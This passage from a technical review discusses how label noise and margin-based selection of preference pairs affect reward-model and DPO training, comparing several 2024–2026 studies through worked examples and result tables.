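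Labelling errors do more damage when they favour one side. The general model of Qu and colleagues has two flip rates, one for each direction. Suppose the better answer is also the shorter one, and raters who like length flip 30% of the labels that should favour the shorter answer but only 10% of those that should favour the longer one. For any true margin below 0.69, most labels then favour the worse answer, so the model learns the wrong order from near-ties, and collecting more labels only makes it more certain of that order. At a margin of 2, 63% of labels still favour the better answer, so the model still learns the right order from clear pairs.

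### Agreement rises with the gap

Several recent datasets show how reliable labels are at different gaps. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests AI agents on redrawing scientific figures as editable slides. A judge model scores each slide out of 100, and people compare pairs of slides without knowing which agent made them. *ReFigBench* takes 2,990 comparisons in which a person preferred one slide and sorts them by the gap between the judge's scores. It repeats the analysis with the average of three judge runs, leaving out the few pairs with equal averages.

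| Gap in judge's score | Judge and person agree, one run | Judge and person agree, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 points | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 points or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

Averaging made the judge more reliable in every band, but below 2 points it still agreed with people barely more often than chance. The human labels were noisy too, since people who judged the same pair agreed 59.1% of the time.

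In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked people to rate two responses to each of 100 prompts. About nine people read each response and about nine others listened to it. GPT-4o also rated the responses, and the researchers sorted the prompts by the gap between its two ratings. A single rater picked the same winner as the full panel on 49–52% of the prompts with the narrowest gaps and 76–78% of those with the widest. GPT-4o's gap correlated only loosely with how well people agreed (0.38 for text and 0.23 for audio). Raters also gave longer responses higher scores in both formats, and a one-sided error like this can reverse a near-tie.

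*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern for long research answers. Human annotators agreed less with each other and with automatic evaluators when the systems were close in quality, and substantially more for three systems of clearly different quality.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had GPT-4 judge each of 512 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data twelve times, and sorted the pairs into fifths by absolute reward-model margin. In the top fifth, GPT-4 was unanimous on more than half the pairs and agreed with the original labels 83% of the time. In the bottom fifth, it agreed with fewer than half the labels. Its verdicts split 9–3 or closer on nearly 40% of the pairs in that fifth, but on most of the others it gave the same verdict at least ten times out of twelve. GPT-4 therefore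 had a consistent preference on many pairs that the reward model scored as near-ties.

These results show that labels on close pairs are nearly random, but not that flips beyond the randomness expected under the Bradley-Terry model are more common there. That model also predicts 50% agreement at a tie and more as the gap widens. A logistic curve that rises by 0.1 per point of the judge's score gives 59% agreement at a gap of 3.5 points and 68% at 7.5. The single-run figures from *ReFigBench* for the bands around those gaps are 58% and 70%, so the randomness in the model could account for most of the pattern. The reversal requires near-ties to be less reliable than the model predicts, and none of these studies measures whether they are.

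### What noise does to searches near the boundary

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, and theoretical results describe how the benefit of querying near a boundary depends on the noise there. Castro and Nowak (2007), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, analyse a threshold like the one in the worked example. They assume that the label probability differs from 50% by an amount proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power κ − 1. With a larger κ, labels stay close to coin tosses over a wider range around the threshold.

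They measure excess error, which is how much more often the learner mispredicts a label than someone who knows the threshold would. The table gives the best possible rates after n labels. The last column follows from those rates, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| κ | Label probability near the threshold | Excess error, chosen queries | Excess error, random queries | Random labels per chosen label, for 1% excess error |
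|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jumps past 50% | Falls exponentially | n^(−1) | Grows without limit as the target error shrinks |
| 2 | Changes linearly | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) | 10 |
| 3 | Changes quadratically | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/5) | 4.6 |
| 10 | Almost flat | n^(−5/9) | n^(−10/19) | 1.6 |

Binary search with perfect labels is the case κ = 1. The exponential rate also holds with some wrong labels, provided the probability of a correct label stays above 50% by a fixed amount right up to the threshold. Bradley-Terry labels have κ = 2 because the logistic curve is nearly straight where it crosses 50%.

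In the worked example under the Bradley-Terry model, random lengths needed only about two and a half times as many labels as near-ties. The advantage of near-ties is larger here because Castro and Nowak assume much less about the labels. Labels far from the threshold still help to locate it if the whole logistic curve is known, but they help little if only the behaviour near the threshold is known.

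A flip rate of 30% at the tie makes the curve 40% as steep, so finding the threshold takes about six times as many labels. But it does not change κ, and querying near the threshold remains the better strategy. κ rises only if the flip rate approaches 50% as the margin approaches zero, as when raters cannot see small differences and guess. If reliability then grows in proportion to the margin, κ is 3, and selecting queries near the threshold still helps, but by less.

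In this theory, choosing queries well never does worse than picking them at random, because the learner can keep some distance from the threshold. The algorithm that Castro and Nowak analyse searches on three staggered grids, so that at least two have no point too close to the threshold. A fixed rule that always takes the smallest margins has no way to keep that distance.

### Do shrinkage and inflation cancel?

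Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, use the third noise model to argue for training on clear pairs. They first show that errors in the reward difference shrink the fitted reward. The logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so an error that widens a positive margin adds less probability than an equal error in the other direction removes. In the example with a true margin of 2, the better response wins 74% of labels instead of 88%, so the fitted margin is 1.05. With enormous errors, either response is equally likely to win each label, and the best fit gives every response a reward of zero.

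They then argue that selecting pairs with large margins pushes the fitted reward back up. If the measured margin includes the error, the largest measured margins tend to come from pairs where the error favoured the chosen response, so the labels on those pairs are more decisive than their true margins warrant.

The first step is sound, and for symmetric errors it holds more generally than the proof shows. The proof assumes that the error is small compared with the margin, which rules out near-ties, but errors of +z and −z average out to a probability closer to 50% however large z is. The step does not cover one-sided errors. If raters favor longer responses, the model learns to favor them too, which changes the direction of its preferences as well as their strength.

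Shrinkage is also a weaker reason to filter data when it affects every margin equally, because the ranking of responses stays the same. In DPO, halving every margin keeps the language model closer to its reference model, but a developer can undo this by halving β. Filtering would be more useful if some margins shrank more than others, as they do when flips concentrate near ties.

The second step depends on how the filter measures the margin. Suppose every pair has a true margin of 2, and the rater's error is +2 or −2 with equal probability.

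| Pairs the filter keeps | Labels for the better response | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 74% | 1.05 |
| Large margins, measured with the rater's own error | 98% | 4 |
| Large margins, measured with an unrelated error | 74% | 1.05 |
| Pairs whose label agrees with a filter that ranks them correctly | 100% | Grows without limit |

No row gives the true margin of 2. That would require about 79% of the kept pairs to have a positive error, and nothing in the selection rule produces that mix. The inflation that Deng and colleagues describe also requires the filter and the rater to make the same errors. When people write the labels and a separate reward model scores them, the model's errors may have little in common with the people's. Inflation can still occur, as in the last row, because a filter that keeps pairs with large signed margins removes labels that contradict its scores.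 Deng and colleagues recognise that the fitted reward can then grow indefinitely, and recommend regularisation or early stopping.

They do not prove that the two biases cancel. Their experiments favour pairs with large margins, but the results would look the same if the filter's only effect were to remove bad labels.

### Training on one band of margins at a time

In an earlier paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured what a reward model learns from pairs in each range of margins. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, each with the examples in a different order, and defined the strength of a preference as the average of its ten signed margins. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, which makes them contradicted pairs.

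In one near-tie, a user wanted help setting up a running routine. The chosen response asked what kind of running interested the user, and the rejected one asked what kind of programme. The average margin between them was 0.003. The ten models generally produced similar scores for such pairs, with the least variation in the middle of the range and the most at the two ends.

On held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the group of 500 with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group near zero, and only 16.4% in the group with the lowest strength. Its agreement on near-ties was therefore close to chance, and it would have reversed most of the labels in the lowest group.

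The researchers then split the training pairs into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each.

| Training pairs, from lowest strength | Typical margin | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Negative | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | Around zero | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Positive | Well above guessing |
| Highest 10% alone | Very large | Good, but not the best |

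Reversing the labels of the lowest 20% of pairs made those pairs useful for training. When the model was trained on the highest 10%, its training loss fell rapidly towards zero while its loss on held-out pairs rose. The researchers attribute this to the model learning superficial patterns.

The lowest group, labelled "incorrect", could produce poor results even if no rater made a mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 12% of raters honestly choose the worse response at a margin of 2. Sorting by signed margin puts these minority labels at the bottom. A model trained only on labels that contradict the general pattern will learn the opposite pattern, whether the labels come from carelessness or unusual tastes.

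Labels that accurately reflected a 50/50 preference would also produce the result for near-ties. If every pair in a training set is truly tied, a reward model can fit the labels as well as possible by giving every response the same score, but such a model cannot rank anything. Near-ties can show how many words a worked example is worth, but a model also needs some clearer pairs to learn that worked examples are good. The experiment therefore shows that near-ties are poor training data by themselves, but it does not test what they add to a set that already contains clear pairs.

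### Filtering out the smallest margins

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of removing near-ties from a mixed dataset. They justify the removal by comparing the usual training loss with an ideal one. If p is the probability that the chosen response wins, the ideal loss is the expected loss over both possible labels, which equals the label entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so training uses −log p instead. Lin and colleagues calculate the mean squared difference between the two losses and conclude that it is smaller for pairs with large and consistent margins.

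Their own definitions lead to a different conclusion. Since log[p/(1 − p)] is the margin d, the squared difference for one pair is

squared error = (1 − p)² d²

The product (1 − p)²d² is zero at a tie, where both labels give the same loss. It rises to 0.078 at a margin of about 1.3, then falls to 0.020 at a margin of 3. Lin and colleagues get their result by averaging (1 − p)² and d² separately and multiplying the averages. This is valid only if the two are unrelated, but both depend on the margin.

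The calculation also assumes that the recorded label always picks the response with the higher reward. If the label is drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the single-label loss equals the expected loss on average, so there is no bias to remove. The single-label loss still has variance p(1 − p)d², but this is also zero at a tie. The theory therefore gives no reason to discard near-ties, and the case for the filter depends on its results.

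Lin and colleagues train a reward model on all the pairs, rank the pairs by "preference difference", the absolute value of the reward-model margin, and keep the top 40% to 90%. They then train a new reward model on these pairs and use it for reinforcement learning. For DPO, they rank pairs by the absolute implicit margin of a model already trained with DPO. GPT-4 compares the trained models' answers with the chosen responses in the helpful-harmless test data. The table shows the win rates for the best subset size under each method.

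| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Filtered subset | Share the filter kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Picking the best of several subset sizes makes both the random and the filtered subsets look better relative to the full data. Each win rate also has a standard error of roughly 2 points, because it comes from about 512 prompts. Even so, the filter beat random selection of the same size in nearly every comparison between the reward models. Performance fell when the filter kept less than about half the data. When Lin and colleagues instead kept the pairs with the smallest margins, the reward models' accuracy dropped below 50%.

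The filter uses absolute margins, so it keeps pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one. Its gains therefore cannot come from removing those pairs. This makes the result better evidence against using near-ties than a signed ranking would provide. However, these near-ties are defined by reward-model scores, and GPT-4 consistently chose the same response in many of them.

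The filtered reward models ranked the test pairs about as accurately as models trained on random subsets, but their predicted accuracy was higher, which means their margins were wider. In reinforcement learning, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the language model move further from the reference model. Running the unfiltered reward model with a smaller β would separate this effect from the benefit of cleaner labels, but Lin and colleagues do not report that comparison.

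## Selecting small implicit margins: near-ties and contradicted pairs

Lin and colleagues improved their models by discarding near-ties. Qi and colleagues report gains from training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, which sounds like the opposite approach. But they rank pairs by signed margin, so contradicted pairs come before near-ties. Whether their result supports training on near-ties depends on which kind of pair the rule selects.

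### Keeping the lowest tenth

To score the pairs, Qi and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after preference training with the same model before it. If this training raised the log-probability of the chosen response from −205 to −200 and that of the rejected response from −190 to −180, then with β = 0.1 the implicit rewards would be 0.5 and 1.0, and the margin would be −0.5. The developer calculates this margin for every pair and keeps the tenth of pairs with the lowest margins. Scoring takes four forward passes per pair.

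Qi and colleagues then trained two other models on the selected pairs: a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B and, using DPO, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. They used SHP, with 385,000 human preferences, and three datasets with synthetic labels: Skywork (77,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000). The table gives total RewardBench scores for the reward models and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the DPO models.

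| Dataset | Reward model, lowest 10% | Reward model, random 10% | Reward model, all pairs | DPO, lowest 10% | DPO, random 10% | DPO, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

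The selected tenth beat a random tenth in all eight comparisons, but its results against the full dataset were mixed. Training on all pairs gave a higher RewardBench total than training on the selected tenth for Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. ZIP, a rule that favours text that is hard to compress, gave the best total on RLHFlow, 76.1%. Qi and colleagues write that their subset beats the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but in their reward-model results it beats the full data on 11 of 20 scores (55%).

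Qi and colleagues describe the totals as averages over RewardBench's four categories, but the category scores do not average to the reported figures. On UltraFeedback, a plain average gives 72.6% for the selected tenth and 71.1% for the full data, which reverses their reported order. The order also reverses on RLHFlow, by a smaller amount. Skywork is the only dataset where the full data scores higher on both the reported totals and the plain averages.

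The selection methods differ more on individual categories than on total scores. On Chat-Hard, which pairs good answers with plausible but subtly wrong ones, training on the selected tenth of Skywork gave 77.9%, compared with 64.3% for a random tenth and 68.9% for all pairs. On Reasoning, the selected tenth gave 61.4%, compared with 63.4% for a random tenth and 83.5% for all pairs. The selected tenth also did worse than a random tenth on Reasoning for SHP and RLHFlow, so a developer who cares about mathematics or code has little reason to use this selection rule.

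With DPO, most of the improvement came from having any preference data. The Tulu model's win rate rose from 2.6% to between 16.6% and 19.6% with a random tenth of the data. Selection added 0.9 to 1.3 points. Each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.3 points, so no single gain is convincing, although all four are positive.

Qi and colleagues also varied the share of SHP that they kept for the reward model:

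| Share kept, from the lowest margin | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench total | 62.8% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

They recommend keeping 10–15%, but the large change in the totals is between 5% and 10%. From 10% upwards, the totals stay within 1.3 points of each other.

Length explains some, but not most, of the gain. On Skywork, keeping the longest tenth of the pairs gave a total of 73.0%, 1.1 points better than random selection, while the margin rule was 4.0 points better than random. Dividing each implicit reward by the length of its response lowered the margin rule's total from 75.9% to 74.2%.

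### A ranking without a lower limit

The gradient argument for this method covers only margins of zero or more, but the selection rule keeps every pair whose margin is below a threshold, however negative.

Suppose ten pairs have margins of −6, −4, −2, −0.1, 0, 0.2, 1, 3, 5 and 8. The three pairs closest to a tie have margins of −0.1, 0 and 0.2. Ranking by signed margin instead selects the pairs at −6, −4 and −2, where the scoring model rates the rejected response well above the chosen one.

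In a real dataset, which pairs the rule selects depends on how often the scoring model contradicts the labels. If it contradicts 2% of them, the lowest tenth consists mostly of pairs with small positive margins. If it contradicts more than 10%, every selected pair is a contradicted one, and the rule leaves out the contradicted pairs with margins nearest to zero. Such a rate would not be unusual. Wang and colleagues' ten reward models, for example, contradicted about a quarter of the labels in their own training data.

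Another problem with the argument about gradients is that a pair's weight depends on its margin under the model in training, whereas the rule uses its margin under the scoring model. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) makes this point about selecting pairs by their gap in rubric scores. Implicit margins under the model in training all start at zero, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whether the scoring model gave it a margin of −5 or 5. Selection by margin may still find useful pairs, but the gradient formula does not explain why it would.

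### Why a model contradicts a label

The scoring model rates the two responses in a near-tie about equally. In a contradicted pair, it rates the rejected response clearly higher, so either the model or the label may be wrong.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which a reward model marked an incorrect answer as chosen and the correct one as rejected. The language model's implicit rewards were −8.9 for the chosen answer and −3.4 for the rejected one, so the margin (chosen minus rejected) was −5.5, in favour of the correct answer. Training on this pair would teach the model to prefer the incorrect answer.

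Other labels are only doubtful. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how likely each label is to be correct. In one pair it describes, from a version of UltraFeedback, the prompt asks for a single number from 1 to 14 that gives the topic of a text. The chosen response starts with the correct number but continues with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, many of them wrong. *RE-PO* gives this label about a 4% chance of being correct. A rater who applied the instructions strictly would reverse the label, but one who looked only at the first number might defend it.

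In a third kind of case, the label is right and the scoring model is wrong. If the model scores "418" above the correct answer, "408", for 17 × 24, the pair has a negative margin. Training on this pair would help any model that makes the same mistake more than training on most near-ties would.

Some developers remove all contradicted pairs. The curation method in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, drops every pair whose rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one, which removes corrections along with wrong labels. The signed ranking keeps both, so its value depends on the proportion of each.

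### What the selected tenth contains

The appendix to Qi and colleagues' paper describes how much the selected tenth of the Skywork pairs overlaps with the pairs that other rules select, and how long its responses are. It does not report how many of the margins are negative or how many of the labels are wrong.

Response lengths weakly suggest that the selected pairs come from the negative end of the margin distribution rather than from near-ties. Chosen responses average 2,198 tokens in the selected pairs, compared with 2,057 in the whole dataset, and rejected responses average 2,506, compared with 2,337. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so longer responses tend to produce margins further from zero in both directions. Near-ties should therefore be somewhat shorter than average, while pairs with strongly negative margins should be longer.

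The SHP results support the same conclusion. The lowest 5% contains about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the selected tenth of UltraFeedback, yet it produced a much worse reward model (62.8% against 73.3%). Lack of data is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the two datasets differ in other ways. If wrong labels are concentrated among the most negative margins, adding the next 5% would dilute them, which could explain the rise to 70.6%. Qi and colleagues do not report results for a random 5% of SHP, which would be a useful comparison.

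Most of the labels in the selected tenth are probably right. Wang and colleagues' reward model did worse than guessing when they trained it on the lowest fifth of their pairs, but the reward models that Qi and colleagues trained on the lowest tenth scored between 70.6% and 75.9%, which would be hard to achieve if most of the labels were reversed. So either the scoring model contradicts few labels and the selected pairs are mainly near-ties, or it contradicts many and is often wrong when it does.

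The strong results on Chat-Hard are consistent with either possibility. Pairs in which the scoring model gave an appealing but wrong answer the higher score would be good preparation for a test built from such answers, but near-ties may also teach fine distinctions. Counting the negative margins would give the number of contradicted pairs, but someone would also have to check a sample of the labels to find out whether the model or the label is usually wrong.

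### Separating the three regions

Deng and colleagues tested near-ties and contradicted pairs separately. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on sets of 2,000 pairs with the most positive, near-zero or most negative margins. They did this for both implicit and reward-model margins.

The implicit margins came from another copy of Llama 3.2 3B, trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. The reward-model margins came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The near-zero group is a random sample of pairs with margins between −1 and 1, taken after removing outliers with extreme margins. The implicit margins leave out the factor β. Multiplying by β = 0.1 shrinks the range to −0.1 to 0.1, so the scoring model gives each label a 47.5% to 52.5% chance of being right. Reward-model margins between −1 and 1 correspond to chances of 27% to 73%, so those pairs are not as close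 to ties.

The datasets were TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | Helpful-harmless | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2,000 | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
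| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Reward-model margin, most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward-model margin, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward-model margin, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Near-ties did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points, while the pairs with the most negative margins did worse by 14 to 57 points. A rule that mixes the two groups can therefore make near-ties look much more harmful than they are. The deficit for near-ties is also less certain. The tests on TL;DR and the helpful-harmless data used only 400 prompts each, so gaps of 3 or 4 points could be chance, and Deng and colleagues did not repeat their training runs. The gaps of 6 and 10 points on UltraFeedback, which used 805 prompts, are less likely to be chance.

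Clear pairs beat random ones in four cases out of six. On the helpful-harmless data, the pairs with the largest reward-model margins scored 2 points below random pairs, which is within the noise. Deng and colleagues suggest that the reward model was scoring unfamiliar kinds of preference. On TL;DR, the pairs with the largest implicit margins gave 30.8%, far below random pairs and also below near-ties. Length is one possible cause, though Deng and colleagues do not test it. A sum over tokens can favour long summaries, while GPT-4 was instructed to look for concise ones on this dataset. Training on the full TL;DR dataset also did worse than training on 2,000 random pairs, so what a model learns from those labels does not match GPT-4's judgment well.

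Training loss fell quickly on the most positive pairs and about as fast on the most negative ones. On the near-zero pairs, it levelled off at a much higher value, as one would expect if no consistent pattern connects their labels. The most negative pairs, which are the contradicted ones, are therefore easy to learn on their own, and look difficult in a mixed dataset only because the other pairs train the model towards the opposite preferences. A fast-falling loss is thus no evidence of good labels, and a filter on absolute margins would combine the most positive and most negative pairs, which have opposite effects.

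### How BeeS combines the margins

Because of the exceptions in the table, Deng and colleagues did not rely on either margin alone. The two margins were only weakly correlated, and many pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative reward-model margins. Their method, BeeS, favours pairs with large positive margins on both.

It first converts each margin m to a number between 0 and 1:

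p = (m − L) / (U − L)

The lower limit L is −2, and any margin below it counts as −2. The method sets the upper limit U for each dataset so that few margins exceed it, and treats those that do as equal to U. It then combines the two numbers:

combined score = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

The following examples assume an upper limit of 8 for both margins.

| Reward-model margin | Implicit margin | p₁ and p₂ | Combined score |
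|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 6 | −2 or lower | 0.8 and 0 | 0 |

A strongly negative margin on either measure usually rules a pair out, and a pair tied on both measures ranks near the bottom. It is better to treat p as a ranking score than as a probability. Deng and colleagues call it the probability that the label is correct, but a margin of zero gives 0.2 when it should give 0.5.

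With 2,000 pairs, BeeS reached 83.3% on TL;DR, 17 points above the best result from selecting by a single margin. It scored 90.3% on the helpful-harmless data, slightly below selecting the largest implicit margins, and 91.7% on UltraFeedback, about level with selecting the largest reward-model margins. Combining the measures helped most on TL;DR, where the implicit margin failed by itself.

Deng and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of the data. They used UltraFeedback and a variant, Llama-UltraFeedback, in which a reward model picks the best and worst of five responses from a Llama model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

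| Starting model and dataset | Random | Largest reward-model margins | Largest implicit margins | BeeS | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, UltraFeedback | 12.3% | 16.6% | 19.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.7% | 26.3% | 29.7% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | 11.6% | 21.1% | 18.9% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 31.5% | 35.1% | 33.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

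Selecting pairs with large margins beat random selection by 2 to 10 points, even after the correction for length. BeeS improved on the better single margin by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. BeeS also worked when new pairs came from the model in training. Over three rounds of DPO, keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs in each round raised the Instruct model's final win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%.

The evidence against near-zero implicit margins comes only from the runs with 2,000 pairs, because these larger runs do not test small implicit margins. Their "Low-Gap" subset has a small gap in a different measure, which reflects how closely a response is tied to its prompt. Low-Gap pairs beat random ones in three of the four settings.

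### What could reconcile the results

Both studies used UltraFeedback, so a difference in datasets cannot fully explain their conflicting results. On that dataset, Qi and colleagues selected the lowest tenth of pairs by implicit margin and got a win rate about 1 point above random selection. Deng and colleagues selected the 2,000 pairs with the most negative margins and got a win rate 46 points below random selection. Deng and colleagues also compared answers with those of an older and weaker model, which spreads win rates over a wider range but cannot turn a gain into a loss.

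The difference between the scoring models is a more promising explanation. Deng and colleagues used a model trained on a sample of the dataset it then scored, so when it firmly contradicts a label, that label is probably inconsistent with the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues used a model with separate, longer preference training. It may contradict a label because the dataset reflects different preferences or because the model is wrong, and such labels can be worth learning from.

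Only part of this explanation has been tested. Qi and colleagues replaced their scoring model with versions of Gemma 2 and Tulu 3, which gave RewardBench totals on Skywork of 74.9% and 75.0%, compared with 75.9% for the original. They infer that models largely agree on which pairs are difficult, but they do not report how many pairs the three selections share. All three scoring models were also finished, publicly released models, unlike a small model trained on 2,000 pairs. Deng and colleagues found that implicit margins from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated, but they did not test a model from another family.

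Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found larger differences between models. They compute each pair's implicit margin from the model in training, after a short warm-up, and measure how much the pair's loss falls when the model trains on a validation set. They then keep the pairs in the middle range of both measures. The selections overlapped more for models from the same family than for models from different families, so it is risky to assume that one model's difficult pairs are difficult for another. Different selections could still train equally good models.

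Their results also bear on which end of the ranking harms training. In a preliminary experiment, they split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence, which measures how closely a pair's gradient matches the validation set's gradient. Further training on the lowest third made small models worse at ranking held-out pairs, until the average margin on the held-out pairs was negative. The middle third worked best, and the highest third led to overfitting. Influence and implicit margin correlated at up to 0.67, so pairs with low margins tended to fall in the harmful third.

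In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept 64% of the UltraFeedback pairs for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on these gave a win rate of 84.0% over the model's starting point, compared with 77.6% for all the pairs and 64.3% for the discarded ones. The discarded pairs come from both ends of the ranking, so this comparison does not show whether contradicted pairs or very clear ones lowered the win rate. It suggests that neither the lowest tenth nor the highest tenth is the best choice when the developer can keep more than half the data.

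Subset size may matter because it determines how far into the negative end a selection reaches. On UltraFeedback, 2,000 pairs are 3% of the data, while Qi and colleagues kept 10%. The sharp improvement on SHP between 5% and 10% fits this account, but it comes from reward models on one dataset. Nobody has varied the size of a DPO subset taken from the lowest margins.

The biggest gap is in the baselines, because Qi and colleagues did not train on the tenth of pairs with the largest margins under the same scoring model, or on the tenth closest to zero. Their nearest substitute is a baseline they call SDPO, after Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO. That method ranks pairs by nearly the same quantity and keeps the opposite end. SDPO did worse than training on the lowest tenth on all four datasets. However, Qi and colleagues describe SDPO as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model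 uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues rank pairs by validation loss, so it is unclear whether the baseline reproduces their method.

Three more training runs on UltraFeedback, using Qi and colleagues' scoring model, would settle much of this. The first would use the tenth of pairs with the largest positive margins, and the second would use the tenth with margins closest to zero. The third would use the original lowest tenth, but with each contradicted pair replaced by the pair with the next-lowest positive margin. If the gain over random selection disappeared in the third run, it came from the contradicted pairs, and the original result would be evidence about correcting a model's mistakes rather than about near-ties.

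## Why reward-model margins and the model's own margins give opposite advice

Selection rules that keep the pairs with the largest reward-model margins often disagree with rules that keep the pairs with the smallest implicit margins. The egg timing and the remark about protein, for example, usually have a large margin on both measures, so the first kind of rule keeps the pair and the second discards it.

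Both rules can be right because the margins measure different things. A large reward-model margin means that a well-trained model should clearly prefer the chosen response. A small implicit margin means that the model about to be trained does not yet clearly prefer it. Deng and colleagues found that the two margins are only weakly correlated. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) groups both under margin-based selection and treats uncertainty-based selection as a separate approach, but pairs with small implicit margins are pairs the model is uncertain about.

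The most useful pairs should meet both conditions. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022) makes a similar case for ordinary labelled data. Its method scores each example by its loss under the model in training minus its loss under a second model, trained on held-out data. An example that the model already knows scores low because its loss is already low. A mislabelled example also scores low, because its loss is high under both models. High scores therefore go to examples that the model cannot yet predict but could learn to.

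### A score for what is left to learn

Huang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to preference pairs. By the derivation of DPO, the implicit margin m equals the reward-model margin R for every pair once training reaches the optimum. Before then, |R − m| measures how far a pair's implicit margin is from its optimal value.

This distance is also large when m is well above R. DPO cannot close such a gap, because its gradient always widens the margin in favour of the chosen response. Huang and colleagues therefore drop the absolute value, which leaves R − m. To limit the effect of wrong labels, they then take the absolute value of each margin separately:

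alignment potential = |R| − |m|

The margins in this table are invented. The reward model can check arithmetic, but the language model cannot multiply.

| Chosen and rejected response | Reward-model margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| An egg timing and a remark about protein | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| "408" and "418" for 17 × 24 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Two equivalent egg timings | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
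| "Red" and "green" as a colour of the rainbow | 0.1 | 2.5 | −2.4 |

Both single-margin rules would keep the arithmetic pair and discard the pair about colours. They disagree about the two egg pairs. Both egg pairs have low alignment potential, because the model already prefers the timing to the remark about protein in one, and there is almost nothing to learn from the two equivalent timings in the other.

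Huang and colleagues compute a different score from the one they derive. Since DPO's implicit margins all start at zero, the derived score would rank pairs by their reward-model margins. Instead, they use the average log-probability per token, which is the reward in SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. The result that m equals R at the optimum does not carry over to this quantity. An average log-probability also reflects how likely the model is to write a response, which may have little to do with the response's quality. The computed score is therefore a plausible heuristic, but it does not follow from the DPO formula.

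### Why the absolute values came back

The mislabelled pair from Huang and colleagues shows the effect of the absolute values. The prompt is a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, with an instruction to reply "No answer" if the passage doesn't include the name. It doesn't, so "No answer" is correct, but the reward model scored another answer 6.2 higher. The language model's own margin was 5.5 in favour of "No answer", so m is −5.5.

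without absolute values: 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7

with absolute values: 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7

A score of 11.7 is nearly seven times the dataset's average for R − m, so the pair would rank among the most valuable. A score of 0.7 is below the average alignment potential of about 1.3.

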